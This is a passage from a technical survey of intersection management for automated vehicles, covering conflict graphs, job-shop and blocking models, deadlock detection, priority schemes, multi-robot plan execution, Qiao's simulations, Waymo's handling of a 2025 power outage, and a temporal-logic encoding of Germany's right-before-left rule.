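Gregoire's graph has one arc per pair of cars, so whichever goes first does so everywhere their paths meet. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Graph-Based Modeling, Scheduling, and Verification for Intersection Management of Intelligent Vehicles*, allow the order to differ from place to place. They divide the junction into conflict zones, each of which holds at most one car at a time, like a block. Each vertex of their timing conflict graph stands for one car in one zone on its route. The edges are of three types:

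- A route edge (Type 1) leads from a car's use of one zone to its use of the next.
- A lane edge (Type 2) joins two cars from the same lane that use the same zone. The car in front goes first.
- Order edges (Type 3) join two cars from different lanes that use the same zone. They come in pairs, one in each direction, because the order is still open.

To make a schedule, a program deletes one edge from each pair of order edges.

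In *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Job-Shop Scheduling for Intelligent Intersection Management*, Huang, Lin and colleagues give an example with four zones and three cars, P, Q and R. P needs zones 2, 3 and 4, in that order. Q, behind P in the same lane, needs only zone 2. R comes from another lane and needs zones 4, 1 and 2, in that order. The graph has seven vertices, four route edges and one lane edge. It also has three pairs of order edges, for P and R in zone 2, P and R in zone 4, and Q and R in zone 2. There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose one edge from each pair.

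### Cars as jobs, zones as machines

Factories have long faced the same choice in job shops, where each job has to visit certain machines in a given order and each machine handles one job at a time. Scheduling researchers represent this with a disjunctive graph, in which fixed arcs follow each job's route and each open link joins two jobs that need the same machine. They schedule the jobs by choosing a direction for every open link without creating a loop. Huang and colleagues treat cars as jobs and zones as machines. The route and lane edges become fixed arcs, and each pair of order edges becomes an open link.

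In a factory, a worker can take a finished part off a machine and put it on a shelf until the next machine is free, but a car that has crossed a zone must stay there until it can enter the next one. No other car can use the zone in the meantime. Huang and colleagues call this the blocking constraint.

A case with two cars and two adjoining zones shows why it matters. A needs zone 1 and then zone 2, while B needs zone 2 and then zone 1. This can happen when two long lorries from opposite directions turn behind each other, so that their paths cross twice. Suppose the scheduler lets A go first in zone 1 and B go first in zone 2. Write A1 for A's use of zone 1, and so on. The plain graph has four arcs:

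- A1 → A2 and B2 → B1, from the routes,
- A1 → B1, because A goes first in zone 1,
- B2 → A2, because B goes first in zone 2.

The graph has no loop, because no arc leads into A1 or B2 and none leads out of A2 or B1. A factory could carry out this order. But at the junction, A drives into zone 1 and B into zone 2, and then each needs the zone the other is in, so they block each other permanently.

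The arc A1 → B1 is too weak, because B can enter zone 1 only after A has left it, and A leaves zone 1 only by entering zone 2. If A2 and B1 stand for the moments when A enters zone 2 and B enters zone 1, the graph needs the arc A2 → B1. Likewise, A can enter zone 2 only after B has moved on to zone 1, so the graph also needs the arc B1 → A2, which forms a loop with A2 → B1.

The cars can cross safely if A goes first in both zones. With 2 seconds for each zone, the times are as follows.

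| Event | Condition | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A enters zone 1 | none | 0 s |
| A enters zone 2 | A has crossed zone 1 | 2 s |
| A leaves the junction | A has crossed zone 2 | 4 s |
| B enters zone 2 | A has left zone 2 | 4 s |
| B enters zone 1 | B has crossed zone 2 and A has left zone 1 | 6 s |
| B leaves the junction | B has crossed zone 1 | 8 s |

B waits 4 seconds. If B goes first in both zones, A waits 4 seconds instead. The remaining choice, B first in zone 1 and A first in zone 2, creates a loop even in the plain graph, because each car would have to wait outside the junction until the other had finished crossing it.

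Scheduling researchers have a version of the disjunctive graph for blocking, called the alternative graph. Each choice in an alternative graph is between two arcs that join different events, rather than between an arc and its reverse. For zone 1, the choice is between "A enters zone 2 before B enters zone 1" and "B leaves the junction before A enters zone 1".

### Entry times and the cost of an order

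Once a loop-free order is in place, the earliest entry times follow from it. A car may have to satisfy several conditions before it can enter a zone, and the one satisfied last determines the time. For each event v,

t(v) = max { r(v), t(u) + w(u, v) for every arc u → v }.

Here r(v) is the earliest time the car could reach v without other traffic. The weight w(u, v) is the crossing time if the arc follows a car's route, and zero or a clearance time if the arc makes one car wait for another. A program can work through the events in any order that agrees with the arcs. When all cars are ready at time 0, t(v) is the length of the longest path to v. In the table above, B's exit at 8 seconds comes from the path through both of A's zones and both of B's.

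Huang (2025), in *Analysis of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Protocol Design for Distributed Intersection Management*, divides the time for each zone into two parts. The passing time runs from when the car is fully in a zone until it is ready to leave. The edge waiting time runs from when it starts to leave until it is fully in the next zone. This is more realistic than treating the move between zones as instant, because a car moving between zones occupies part of both.

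The formula also gives the cost of each possible order for P, Q and R. Suppose each zone takes 2 seconds, P and R are ready at time 0, and Q is ready at time 2. Three of the eight choices contain a loop. The others give these total delays:

| First in zone 2, P or R | First in zone 4, P or R | First in zone 2, Q or R | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | R | Q | 0 s |
| P | R | R | 4 s |
| P | P | Q | 6 s |
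| R | R | R | 12 s |
| P | P | R | 16 s |

In the best order nobody waits. P and R each go first in the zone they reach first, much like A and B in the order that deadlocked. They get through because P can move on into zone 3 and R into zone 1 before they need each other's zones. If one car had to go first in every zone, as in Gregoire's priority graph, the best total would be 6 seconds.

This depends on the zones being at least as long as the cars. If zone 3 is shorter than P, P's rear is still in zone 2 when its front reaches zone 4, and the cars can still block each other. Smaller zones let more cars use the junction at once, but the graph then has to show that a car occupies several zones at the same time.

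### Testing an order for deadlock

Lin, Hsu and colleagues derive verification methods that can guarantee that no deadlock occurs. According to Huang's thesis, these methods find potential deadlocks in the graph, which turns scheduling into a problem of removing loops. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a paper on how vehicles can detect and recover from deadlocks, mentions earlier verification work that used graphs and Petri nets. A Petri net models a system as tokens that move between places, so a token can stand for a car and a place for a zone.

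To test for deadlock, a program creates a node for every entry into a zone and every exit from the junction. It adds the route arcs and, wherever one car precedes another in a zone, a blocking arc from the first car's move out of the zone to the second car's move in. It then searches for a loop, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes and arcs.

If the graph has no loop, the cars can't get stuck. At least one of the remaining moves has no unfinished move before it, because otherwise one could trace the arcs backwards forever, which in a finite graph requires a loop. The car due to make that move can do so as soon as it has crossed its current zone. Each move leaves one fewer to make, so every car eventually leaves.

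An easy way to pass the test is to put all the cars in a single order and use it in every zone. Every arc between cars then points from an earlier car to a later one, so the arcs cannot form a loop. Huang's thesis orders the cars by earliest arrival time and breaks ties in favour of the higher vehicle number. The cars send each other short messages about the zones they are moving between, and each car works out from its own copy of the graph whether it may proceed. The thesis reports that the system remained robust when up to 55 per cent of messages went missing. Each car receives the others' routes and earliest arrival times at the start, so the messages that may go missing only report progress.

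The 2019 paper instead uses a central algorithm to remove loops, which it reports was effective and efficient in experiments. Huang and colleagues built on its deadlock test to compare two other schedulers. The greedy one schedules a car's next zone as soon as it can, unless the test shows this could cause deadlock. The other is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each extra second of delay. The team tested four ways of dividing a junction into zones. At high traffic densities the network could outperform the greedy scheduler, but it performed worse as the number of cars in a group grew. The system therefore splits a stream of traffic into groups, for example 30 cars into three groups of about ten. This split can exclude the best overall order.

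Computer scientists list four conditions that have to hold together for a deadlock. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation* applies them to cars that ask one another for permission to cross:

- Mutual exclusion: only one car at a time may use the junction.
- Holding: a car keeps the permissions it already has while it waits for the rest.
- No preemption: nobody can take a permission away.
- Circular wait: each car waits for a permission that depends on the next.

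*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* keeps the first condition because it prevents collisions. If two cars send requests at the same time and each needs the other's permission, the car with the newer request withdraws it and lets the other go. This works while both cars are still outside the junction, but a car already inside can withdraw only by reversing. *A-DRIVE* notes that earlier work on coordination did not consider how vehicles recover from a deadlock.

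### Can a ring of cars move together?

Suppose four cars fill the four zones in the middle of a junction, and each needs the zone ahead of it. *Autonomous and Connected Intersection Crossing Traffic Management using Discrete-Time Occupancies Trajectory* (2017) counts this as a deadlock because each car's next zone is occupied, but Qiao's definition of a traffic flow allows all four to advance in the same step.

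Both views fit the formula for entry times. Each car may enter the next zone no earlier than the car ahead leaves it. Round the ring, the entry times must satisfy t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ t₃ ≥ t₄ ≥ t₁, so all four must be equal. If each zone has to stay empty for even a tenth of a second between cars, no solution exists. The ring therefore deadlocks if following is banned or if the plan allows for one late step.

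Gregoire describes a similar case in which four vehicles at constant speed pass one another with no gap between them. The priorities are feasible in theory, but he considers them too risky to count as feasible in practice. A designer who agrees can keep the loop test unchanged and reject every ring.

In the two-zone example, A and B form a ring of two. If they entered each other's zones at the same time, they would swap places, which Qiao's third condition forbids. Moving together would not help the four cars that yield to the right either, since they all need the same block.

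### Checking safety by solving a schedule

So far, the constraint arcs have helped to choose an order for cars that can still stop. If the cars are close to the junction and moving fast, it may be unclear whether any safe order is left. Ahn and Del Vecchio (2015), in *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling*, study a supervisor that overrides human drivers only when necessary. Every tenth of a second, it checks whether the cars could still avoid all collisions if the drivers continued as they are for one more step. If they could not, it applies a safe set of controls that it stored in the previous step.

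This safety question is equivalent to a job-shop problem. For each car j and conflict area i, let R be the earliest time at which the car can enter, D the latest, T the time at which it does enter, and P the earliest time at which it can then be out again. The cars can avoid a collision if and only if there are entry times such that

- R_ij ≤ T_ij ≤ D_ij for every car and area on its route,
- if car j enters area i before car k, then P_ij ≤ T_ik.

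One direction of the proof is simple, because if the cars have a safe way to drive, their actual entry times satisfy both conditions. For the other direction, Ahn and Del Vecchio note that a car's arrival time varies continuously with its controls, so a car that can arrive at time R and at time D can also arrive at any time in between. One can then construct controls that meet the whole schedule by going through the areas on the car's route in order.

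Suppose two cars are both x metres from an area 10 metres long and can drive at any speed from 5 to 15 metres per second. The first car can leave the area after (x + 10)/15 seconds at the earliest, and the second can delay its entry until x/5 seconds at the latest. A safe schedule exists if (x + 10)/15 ≤ x/5, so x must be at least 5. The supervisor therefore has to intervene before both cars are closer than 5 metres to the area.

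The minimum speed makes the problem hard. In Ahn and Del Vecchio's linear model, cars can change speed instantly but never stop. If they could stop instantly, any car outside the conflict areas could avoid a collision by standing still. The check would then be easy, but it would not detect a deadlock, because cars that block each other without touching are safe.

Alessandro Colombo and Domitilla Del Vecchio had proved the equivalence for junctions with a single conflict area. Ahn and Del Vecchio extended it to many areas, which lets the supervisor interfere less, because two cars can be in the junction together if their paths do not cross. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (2016) adds idle times for periods when a car outside the supervisor's control might be in the junction.

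Job-shop scheduling is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of cars and areas. Ahn and Del Vecchio's largest layout, based on the most dangerous junctions in Massachusetts, has 20 cars and 48 conflict areas. With at least one order to decide per area, there are at least 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Commercial software can rule out most of these without checking them one by one. To use it, Ahn and Del Vecchio write each choice of order as a variable that is 0 or 1 and all the timing conditions as linear inequalities.

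A test with three cars took less than 4 milliseconds per step on an ordinary desktop computer. In the large layout, the supervisor could handle about 25 cars within its limit of 100 milliseconds, and computation time grew exponentially with the number of cars. The model leaves out collisions between cars in the same lane, and more realistic acceleration would make the equations harder to solve.

Finding the best order is computationally hard, and so is finding any safe order when cars are too close to stop. Gregoire points out that many orders will work if the cars are still in a safe state as they approach. A controller can then choose a loop-free order, and keeping the cars to it takes polynomial time.

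### Waiting without limit

A loop-free order gets any fixed group of cars through. But new cars keep arriving, and each can add constraint arcs. At the small junction, every car that arrives from the west adds an arc placing it ahead of B, so B can wait forever without the graph ever containing a loop that a test could detect.

One remedy is to place every new car behind those already in the order. In the system of Qian and colleagues, the controller admits a car only if it can cross at full acceleration with the lowest priority. No later car can take priority over an admitted one. A car waiting for admission has less protection, because the controller processes requests in an arbitrary order and a car starting from a standstill needs a longer gap than one already moving. Gregoire's thesis therefore treats deadlock and whether every request succeeds as separate questions.

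Another remedy is to limit how many later cars may overtake a waiting car in the order. Suppose three cars are ahead of B, at most five later arrivals may go before it, and each takes 2 seconds. B then waits at most 16 seconds. The limit turns the requirement into a deadline, which is a safety property that a program can monitor.

### Settling the order without communication

Cars can also work out the order without sending messages. *Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections* (Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses only each car's own sensors. It assumes that all cars are automated, follow the same algorithm and stay in lanes that show where each car is going.

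At every time step, each car builds a graph that links the nearby cars to the conflict zones they need. It then calculates each car's priority as 1 divided by the time the car would take to reach the junction at its current speed. A car 30 metres away at 15 metres per second needs 2 seconds and has priority 0.5. A car 10 metres away at 2 metres per second needs 5 seconds and has priority 0.2, so the more distant car goes first. Cars already past the entry line have infinite priority.

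The car with the highest priority for a zone acquires it. Any other car that needs the zone predicts when it would enter and when the cars ahead of it in the order would leave. If it would enter at least one second after they leave, it may proceed. A car accelerates if this is true of every zone on its route. Otherwise, it brakes to stop at the entry line.

The proof that no deadlock occurs resembles Gregoire's argument for loop-free graphs. In any ring of waiting cars, one would have the highest priority. It would acquire its zones and stop waiting, so the ring can't exist. The proof requires a strict order, so ties need a rule. Each tied car chooses at random whether to treat itself as first. The probability that two cars are still tied after k steps is 0.5^k, or about one in a thousand after ten steps. If a tie persists, priority goes to the car that reached a set line on the approach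 first.

The proof also requires all cars to rank one another in the same order. Suppose two cars are 2 and 2.1 seconds from the junction. If the first slightly underestimates the second's distance, each may rank the other first, and both brake. With different errors, each may rank itself first, and both accelerate. The cars measure again at the next step, so the disagreement may last only a moment. Soltani and colleagues guarantee that there will be no collisions only when measurements are perfect, short-term predictions are accurate and errors in carrying out the commands are bounded.

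Priority by speed puts stationary cars at a disadvantage. The algorithm ranks a nearly stationary car as if it were moving at a small threshold speed. If that speed is 0.1 metres per second, a car standing 1 metre from the line counts as 10 seconds away, so any car that would arrive sooner takes precedence. To prevent excessive waiting, the algorithm lets a car further back move up and compete for zones once its wait w exceeds

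T₀ + w^β,

where T₀ is a base tolerance and β a constant. With T₀ = 20 seconds and β = 0.5, this happens after 25 seconds, since 20 + √25 = 25. With β = 1 or more, it would never happen, because the tolerance would grow at least as fast as the wait. Even with a suitable β, the rule gives no upper limit on the total wait, as the car still has to win its zones after it has moved up.

Soltani and colleagues simulated a four-way junction without right turns. With traffic peaking at 3,600 cars an hour, the average delay was 0.9 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds when cars acquired zones first come, first served. The gap depends partly on how one implements first come, first served, since Dresner and Stone's reservation system also used it and kept delays below a second in their simulations. At a peak of 4,800 cars an hour, the queue to turn left from the east averaged 1.87 cars, compared with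 8.62 with a traffic light that adapted to the queues.

In heavy traffic the advantage nearly disappeared. The maximum flow was 6,840 cars an hour, about 2 per cent more than the 6,680 at the traffic light. Once the number of cars nearby passes a quarter of what the road could hold in a jam, the cars reach this flow by holding back further from the junction and crossing in groups. This makes some queues longer than they would be at the light, especially where a turning lane conflicts with a busy stream.

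## Turning one control into the other, and comparing them

No traffic light permits exactly the same flows as a give-way sign. At the small junction with the blocks w, s, c, e and n, the sign lets car B enter c at time 1 if w is empty, so an equivalent traffic-light schedule would have to open the arc (s, c) at time 1. The schedule would then also let B enter at time 1 when car A is waiting in w, which the sign forbids. A priority-based control cannot match a traffic light either, because only a red light stops a car at an empty junction.

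Conversion does work for plans that name particular cars. A traffic light and a list of arrival times together produce a timetable of when each car enters each block. A timetable fixes the order of the cars, though many timetables can share the same order. The procedures for converting a timetable to an order and back come from multi-robot planning, where robots often fall behind their timetables.

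### From a timetable to an order

Hönig, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Kinematic Constraints*, turn a timetable into a temporal plan graph, in which each node stands for one robot's entry into one place. For cars and blocks, the procedure is as follows:

1. List the blocks on each car's path, leaving out the steps in which the car waits.
2. Draw a link from each entry to the same car's next entry.
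3. Wherever two cars use the same block, draw a link from the earlier car to the later one.
4. Discard the times.

The link in step 3 must ensure that the first car has left the block, so *Bidirectional Temporal Plan Graph* (2024) starts the link at the first car's entry into its next block, like the blocking arcs in the job-shop model. Under the six-step traffic light, A enters c at time 2 and e at time 3, and B enters c at time 4. The only link between the two cars runs from "A enters e" to "B enters c".

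In *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2018) use moves instead of entries as nodes and call the result an action dependency graph. A robot may start a move only when the other robots have finished every move that has to come first. Each robot reports its finished moves, so the central computer does not have to track positions continuously.

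Some timetables do not give a usable order. For example, if a ring of robots all advance in the same step, the order contains a loop. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) also excludes timetables in which one robot enters a place just as another leaves it. These timetables are safe to carry out, but they take longer than planned because the entering robot starts only after the leaving one has finished.

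### From an order to a timetable

If we know how long each move takes, we can calculate a timetable by using the job-shop model's formula for entry times to find the earliest time for each event. At the small junction, the order "A before B" lets A enter c at time 2 and B at time 3. The traffic light's original timetable had B enter at time 4, so converting it to an order and back lets B enter one step earlier. If the rules forbid a car to enter a block just as another leaves it, B enters at time 4 in both timetables.

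Feng, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Real-Time Rescheduling Algorithm for Multi-robot Plan Execution*, prove the general result that if no robot is delayed, robots that keep only the order from their original timetable never need more total travel time than the timetable did. They need less if the timetable contained unnecessary waits.

The earliest timetable is one of several that fit the order. Suppose both cars must be gone by time 8 and neither stops once it has entered c. A can then enter c at any time from 2 to 5, and B at any later time up to 6, which gives ten timetables. All ten convert back into the same order.

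Hönig and colleagues define slack as the difference between the latest and earliest entry times. Here each car has three steps of slack, but the two cars share those steps. If A enters c at time 5, B has to enter at time 6 and has no slack left.

Their program gives each link a minimum and, if needed, a maximum duration, then picks a timetable by linear programming. The choice of timetable can affect safety. In one simulation, ten robots from each side had to pass through a narrow corridor, which took 106 seconds in total whether the program maximised the slowest speed or minimised total travel time. The robots stayed at least 0.53 metres apart with the first objective, but with the second, the smallest distance between them was less than a robot's diameter.

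### When A is late

Suppose B has been waiting in s since time 1, but A reaches w late. The table shows when each car enters c under the six-step light, the give-way sign and a fixed order in which A must go before B.

| A reaches w | Six-step light | Give-way sign | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, at 1 | A at 2, B at 4 | A at 2, B at 3 | A at 2, B at 3 |
| One step late | A at 7, B at 4 | A at 3, B at 2 | A at 3, B at 4 |
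| Five steps late | A at 7, B at 4 | A at 7, B at 2 | A at 7, B at 8 |
| Never | B at 4 | B at 2 | B never |

The light protects B completely, but to A's disadvantage. Under the fixed order, A loses only the time of its own delay, but B loses all of that time too. If A never comes, B waits for ever. The give-way sign avoids this because it applies only to cars that are present. However, if A reaches w and breaks down there, B also waits for ever under the sign, and only the light lets B through.

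A timetable protects B only if a late car gives up its turn. Suppose A has a slot in c at time 2 and B has one at time 3. If A sets off one step late and still drives in, it enters c at time 3 and collides with B. A priority order doesn't need this rule, because B does not move until A has left.

An order keeps robots safe and free of deadlock through a delay of any length, as long as the delay eventually ends. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* states this condition, and Hönig and colleagues assume in their warehouse system that every robot eventually finishes its move. For junctions, *Robust multirobot coordination using priority encoded homotopic constraints* (2013) shows that with loop-free priorities, all robots get through even if one brakes unexpectedly for a while.

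Hönig and colleagues compared their system with one that follows the timetable step by step, so that no robot starts a step until every robot has finished the previous one. In a 500-second simulation of a warehouse with 50 robots and eight packing stations, their system kept the stations busy 24 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the step-by-step system. Part of the difference arose because the step-by-step robots stopped during replanning, which took 15 seconds on average, while the others kept working.

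### Letting a late car lose its turn

A planner can also leave the order of some pairs of cars open until they arrive. *BTPG-max* (Su, Veerapaneni and Li, 2025) describes a method in which the graph contains both possible links for each such pair. When one car reaches the shared place, the program keeps the link that lets that car go first and deletes the other. At the small junction, B could then cross if A were late, much as under the give-way sign.

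The program can't leave every order open, because some combinations deadlock. In the earlier example, lorry A needs zone 1 and then zone 2, and lorry B needs zone 2 and then zone 1. If A must go first in zone 1 but the order in zone 2 is open, B can arrive early and take zone 2, and the lorries block each other as before.

If instead A must go first in zone 2 and the order in zone 1 is open, the graph still contains a loop, but no deadlock can occur. B can't reach zone 1 until A has passed through both zones, so B can never select the link that would complete the loop. Su and colleagues give an exact test for such harmless loops. With it, their program can leave more orders open than earlier versions could, stopping only when opening another would risk deadlock.

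After a delay happens, Feng and colleagues' program searches for the set of reversals that minimises total travel time, rejecting any that create a loop. A solution always exists, because keeping the original order is one of the options. The best version took less than a second on average on small and medium-sized maps.

Neither method changes any vehicle's path. *Towards Holistic Approach to Robust Execution of MAPF Plans* (2025) distinguishes three responses to a delay: calculating new times, changing the order, and planning new paths. Planning new paths can save the most time but takes the longest to compute, and the new plan may be identical to the old one. In *Should I Replan?* (2026), Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues used a dataset of 12,000 experiments to train a neural network to predict how much time replanning would save. Using its predictions to decide when to replan achieved up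 to 94.6 per cent of the possible savings.

### Qiao's simulations

These studies deal with robots. Qiao compared controls for cars, first in AIM4+, which extends a simulator that builds on Dresner and Stone's work. All the cars were identical and automated.

One test used a junction where cars arrived from three approaches, each with its own fixed rank. As traffic grew, the delay for the highest rank stayed negligible, while the delays for the other two rose non-linearly.

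Another test varied how regularly cars arrived. At 720 vehicles an hour, for example, the program divided the hour into 40 intervals of 90 seconds and gave each a random share of the cars. The more unevenly cars with priority arrived, the longer the others waited on average and the more their delays varied.

For example, suppose ten cars a minute pass on the main road and a car on the side road needs a gap of 5 seconds. If the main-road cars come every 6 seconds, the side-road car waits 2.1 seconds on average and at most 5. If the same ten cars come 2 seconds apart, followed by a long gap, the average wait rises to 4.4 seconds and the longest to 23.

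Qiao's thesis reports that irregular arrivals on one road make delays on the other more irregular. Qiao calls this a bullwhip effect, after the way small changes in customers' orders grow as they pass along a supply chain, but the thesis does not report that the irregularity grows as it passes from one road to the other.

A further test compared three controls with traffic split between two lanes in ratios from 50:50 to 90:10. Fixed priority gave shorter delays as more of the traffic had priority. Time-varying priority blocked one lane completely while the other had its turn, so it worked like a traffic light. Its delay rose sharply when traffic was unbalanced, probably because the quiet lane had more time than it needed. First come, first served followed the same trend with shorter delays.

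Qiao then compared the controls in Gazebo, a robot simulator in which cars have size, acceleration and sensors. Up to 20 cars drove straight across a junction at 54 kilometres an hour. The junction used a signal with two 30-second phases, first-in-first-out, or the virtual roundabout, which lets more cars in from the road already in use. The average delay under the virtual roundabout was 62 per cent of the delay under the signal and 56 per cent of the delay under first-in-first-out.

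Based on these percentages, first-in-first-out caused about 11 per cent more delay than the signal (0.62/0.56 ≈ 1.11). In AIM4+, first-come-first-served had done better than the signal-like control. The Gazebo version let at most two cars cross together, so differences in implementation may explain the reversal.

Leaving more space between cars increased delays under the virtual roundabout and first-in-first-out but had no measurable effect under the signal. The virtual roundabout did better when most cars used the same road. But 20 cars are too few to show whether a steady stream on that road would keep cars on the other roads waiting indefinitely.

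### The fitted delay curves

In a last AIM4+ test, with cars from four approaches, Qiao fitted a curve to the average delay under each control. With f as the traffic flow, the curves are

- fixed priority: 4.233 × 10⁻⁸ · e^(0.02834f) + 7.0244,
- first come, first served: 1.002 × 10⁻⁹ · e^(0.03f) + 7.24,
- time-varying priority: 6.34 × 10⁻⁴ · e^(0.01253f) + 16.17.

They give the following delays.

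| Vehicles an hour | Fixed priority | First come, first served | Time-varying priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 16.5 |
| 600 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 17.3 |
| 700 | 24.5 | 8.6 | 20.3 |
| 800 | 304.2 | 33.8 | 30.5 |

The text of the thesis gives no unit for these delays and no range for the flows behind the fits, so we can't conclude from the fits that time-varying priority is the worst choice in light traffic and the best in heavy traffic. The unit is probably seconds, since the time-varying control runs on a 120-second cycle, but an earlier passage describes average delay as how many times vehicles wait. It is also unclear whether f counts the cars on one approach or at the whole junction.

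The curves can't hold at much higher flows. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, the curve for fixed priority gives a delay of about 86,000, which is almost 24 hours if the unit is seconds. At 800, the ranking of first come, first served and time-varying priority depends on rounding. The thesis prints the exponent for first come, first served as 0.03, which gives a delay of 34. A fitted value of 0.0295 would give about 25, which is better than time-varying priority, while 0.0305 would give about 47, which is worse.

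The curves and the other tests both show that time-varying priority causes more delay than the other two controls in moderate traffic. Fixed priority plausibly deteriorates fastest, because the lowest-ranked approach has to wait for all the others. The flow at which one control starts to outperform another is unknown.

Qiao also concludes that exponential curves describe delay better than Webster's formula, a well-known 1958 formula for traffic lights. The comparison is unfair to the formula because it uses a cycle of 66 seconds, although the simulated cycle lasted 120 seconds. It also sets the junction's maximum flow at 600 vehicles an hour, and the formula gives an infinite delay at that flow.

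### Changing the rules while traffic is moving

Sometimes the authority has to replace the control while cars are on the road. In an example from Thielscher and Zhang, a police car needs to get through a junction with three other cars on it. The roadside system takes over and plans for every car. In order of importance, it aims to get the police car out as early as possible, open as few extra arcs as possible, get the other cars out early, and save them unnecessary moves.

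The police car's ordinary plan takes it through b5, b6, b16 and b17 to b18, and it leaves at step 5. In the emergency plan, the system opens temporary arcs from b5 to b9 and from b9 to b17, and the police car takes this shortcut and leaves at step 4. Two more temporary arcs let other cars into the junction. Compared with the plans printed for the ordinary case, one of the three cars leaves two steps earlier, one leaves one step earlier and one leaves at the same time. The emergency delays no car here, because the system no longer has to follow the traffic lights' schedule.

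The takeover cancels plans the system had already accepted, so every car has to receive its new plan and switch to it at the right moment. If one car kept to its old plan, it could meet the police car on the shortcut. Thielscher and Zhang do not describe how to manage the switch.

To do this, the warehouse system of Hönig and colleagues chooses a few more moves for each robot to complete under the old plan, then traces the links backwards and adds every move these depend on, so no robot following the old plan has to wait for a move in the new one. The new plan starts from the positions the robots will then have reached. At the small junction, if A goes first in the old plan and the system includes B's move into c among the moves to complete, it must also include A's move out of c.

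This lets robots keep moving while the computer plans. But planning takes 15 seconds on average, and in that time a car at 10 metres per second would travel 150 metres under the old plan. Centralised planning for an emergency vehicle has to be much faster, as it was in the four-car example.

### Traffic lights without power

According to Ars Technica's *Power outage paralyzes Waymo robotaxis when traffic lights go out*, drivers must treat a junction as a four-way stop when its traffic light loses power. The order then depends mainly on who arrived first. This rule replaces the light's time-based control with a priority-based one without any authority having to send a message.

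The replacement reduces capacity even if everyone obeys it. In the earlier clearance example, a car took 5 seconds to cross a 20-metre junction from a standstill. If cars cross strictly one at a time, the junction serves 720 cars an hour. A light that lets one stream of cars through at 2-second intervals for 50 seconds of every minute serves 1,500 an hour. The difference is smaller at real four-way stops, where some cars can cross together.

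On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the stationary cars caused traffic jams.

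Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars already treated dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes requested a confirmation check before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up. Waymo acknowledges that the slow responses added to congestion in some cases, but does not say how many cars got stuck or for how long.

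A small excess of requests can cause long waits. If cars send 12 requests a minute and the company can answer 10, 120 requests are waiting after an hour, and a car that sends a new one waits 12 minutes for an answer. Waymo, which had introduced the checks when it had fewer cars on the road, said they had worked in smaller outages.

In a second article, Fortune (2025) noted that automated vehicles are generally programmed to stop when unsure. At a four-way stop, this has the same effect as A breaking down in w. If the stationary car arrived first, a strict order makes everyone else wait for it. Human drivers can decide to go ahead of it, unless it is blocking their way.

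Waymo kept the four-way-stop rule after the outage and began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

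## Whether the encoding says what the law says

A driving manual can state in one sentence that a dark traffic light turns a junction into a four-way stop. A program needs that rule as a formula, and any proof about a control applies only to its formula. If the formula misstates the law, a car can follow a fully verified control and still drive illegally.

The German rule for junctions without signs, which drivers know as "right before left", is a good test because it is short. Maierhofer and colleagues have translated it into metric temporal logic, whose operators can include time limits. The legal text is § 8 of the German road traffic regulations, which Germany's justice ministry publishes online.

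### From paragraph to formula

At the small junction, if there are no signs and traffic drives on the right, car A from the west must give way to car B from the south. With the paper's long names shortened, the rule for A is

G ( left(A, B) ∧ ¬light(A) ∧ cross(A, B) ∧ equal(A, B) → ( ¬inside(A) ∨ G safe(A, B) ) ).

In words, if A approaches from B's left, no working traffic light controls the junction, their paths cross and neither road has priority, then A must either stay out of the junction or avoid endangering B from that moment on. In the paper, "cross" and "equal" are a list of combinations of turns, which the short version merges.

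The difficult part is safe(A, B), which makes two demands:

- While A is in the area where the paths overlap, it must not make B brake, and B must not enter the area within the next second.
- While B is in that area, A must not enter it within the next half second.

The encoding defines "making B brake" to mean that B is at most 15 metres behind A's rear, measured along B's path, and is slowing down by at least 1 metre per second squared.

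Suppose A enters the shared area at 10 metres per second and takes 2.5 seconds to clear it, as in the earlier clearance example. B may then arrive no sooner than 3.5 seconds after A enters. If B is also driving at 10 metres per second, it must be at least 35 metres away when A enters. If A instead starts from a standstill and needs 5 seconds to clear the area, B must be at least 60 metres away.

None of these numbers comes from § 8. Maierhofer and colleagues drew on the statute, court decisions, legal commentary and advice from lawyers, but they list the distances and time limits as parameters that the user sets. The table compares a paraphrase of the legal text with the formula.

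| § 8 | Counterpart in the formula |
|---|---|
| The rule applies at crossings and junctions | A label on the digital map |
| Whoever comes from the right goes first | left(A, B) |
| Priority signs override the rule | equal(A, B), which compares numerical values for the signs |
| Vehicles coming out of a field or forest track do not have this priority | None |
| Drivers who must wait have to show it in good time, especially by driving at moderate speed | None |
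| They may go on only if they can see that they will not endanger the other driver | safe(A, B) |
| Nor may they substantially impede the other driver | The braking test |
| If the view is blocked, they may edge forward carefully | None, because the paper assumes a clear view |

### Where the meaning shifts

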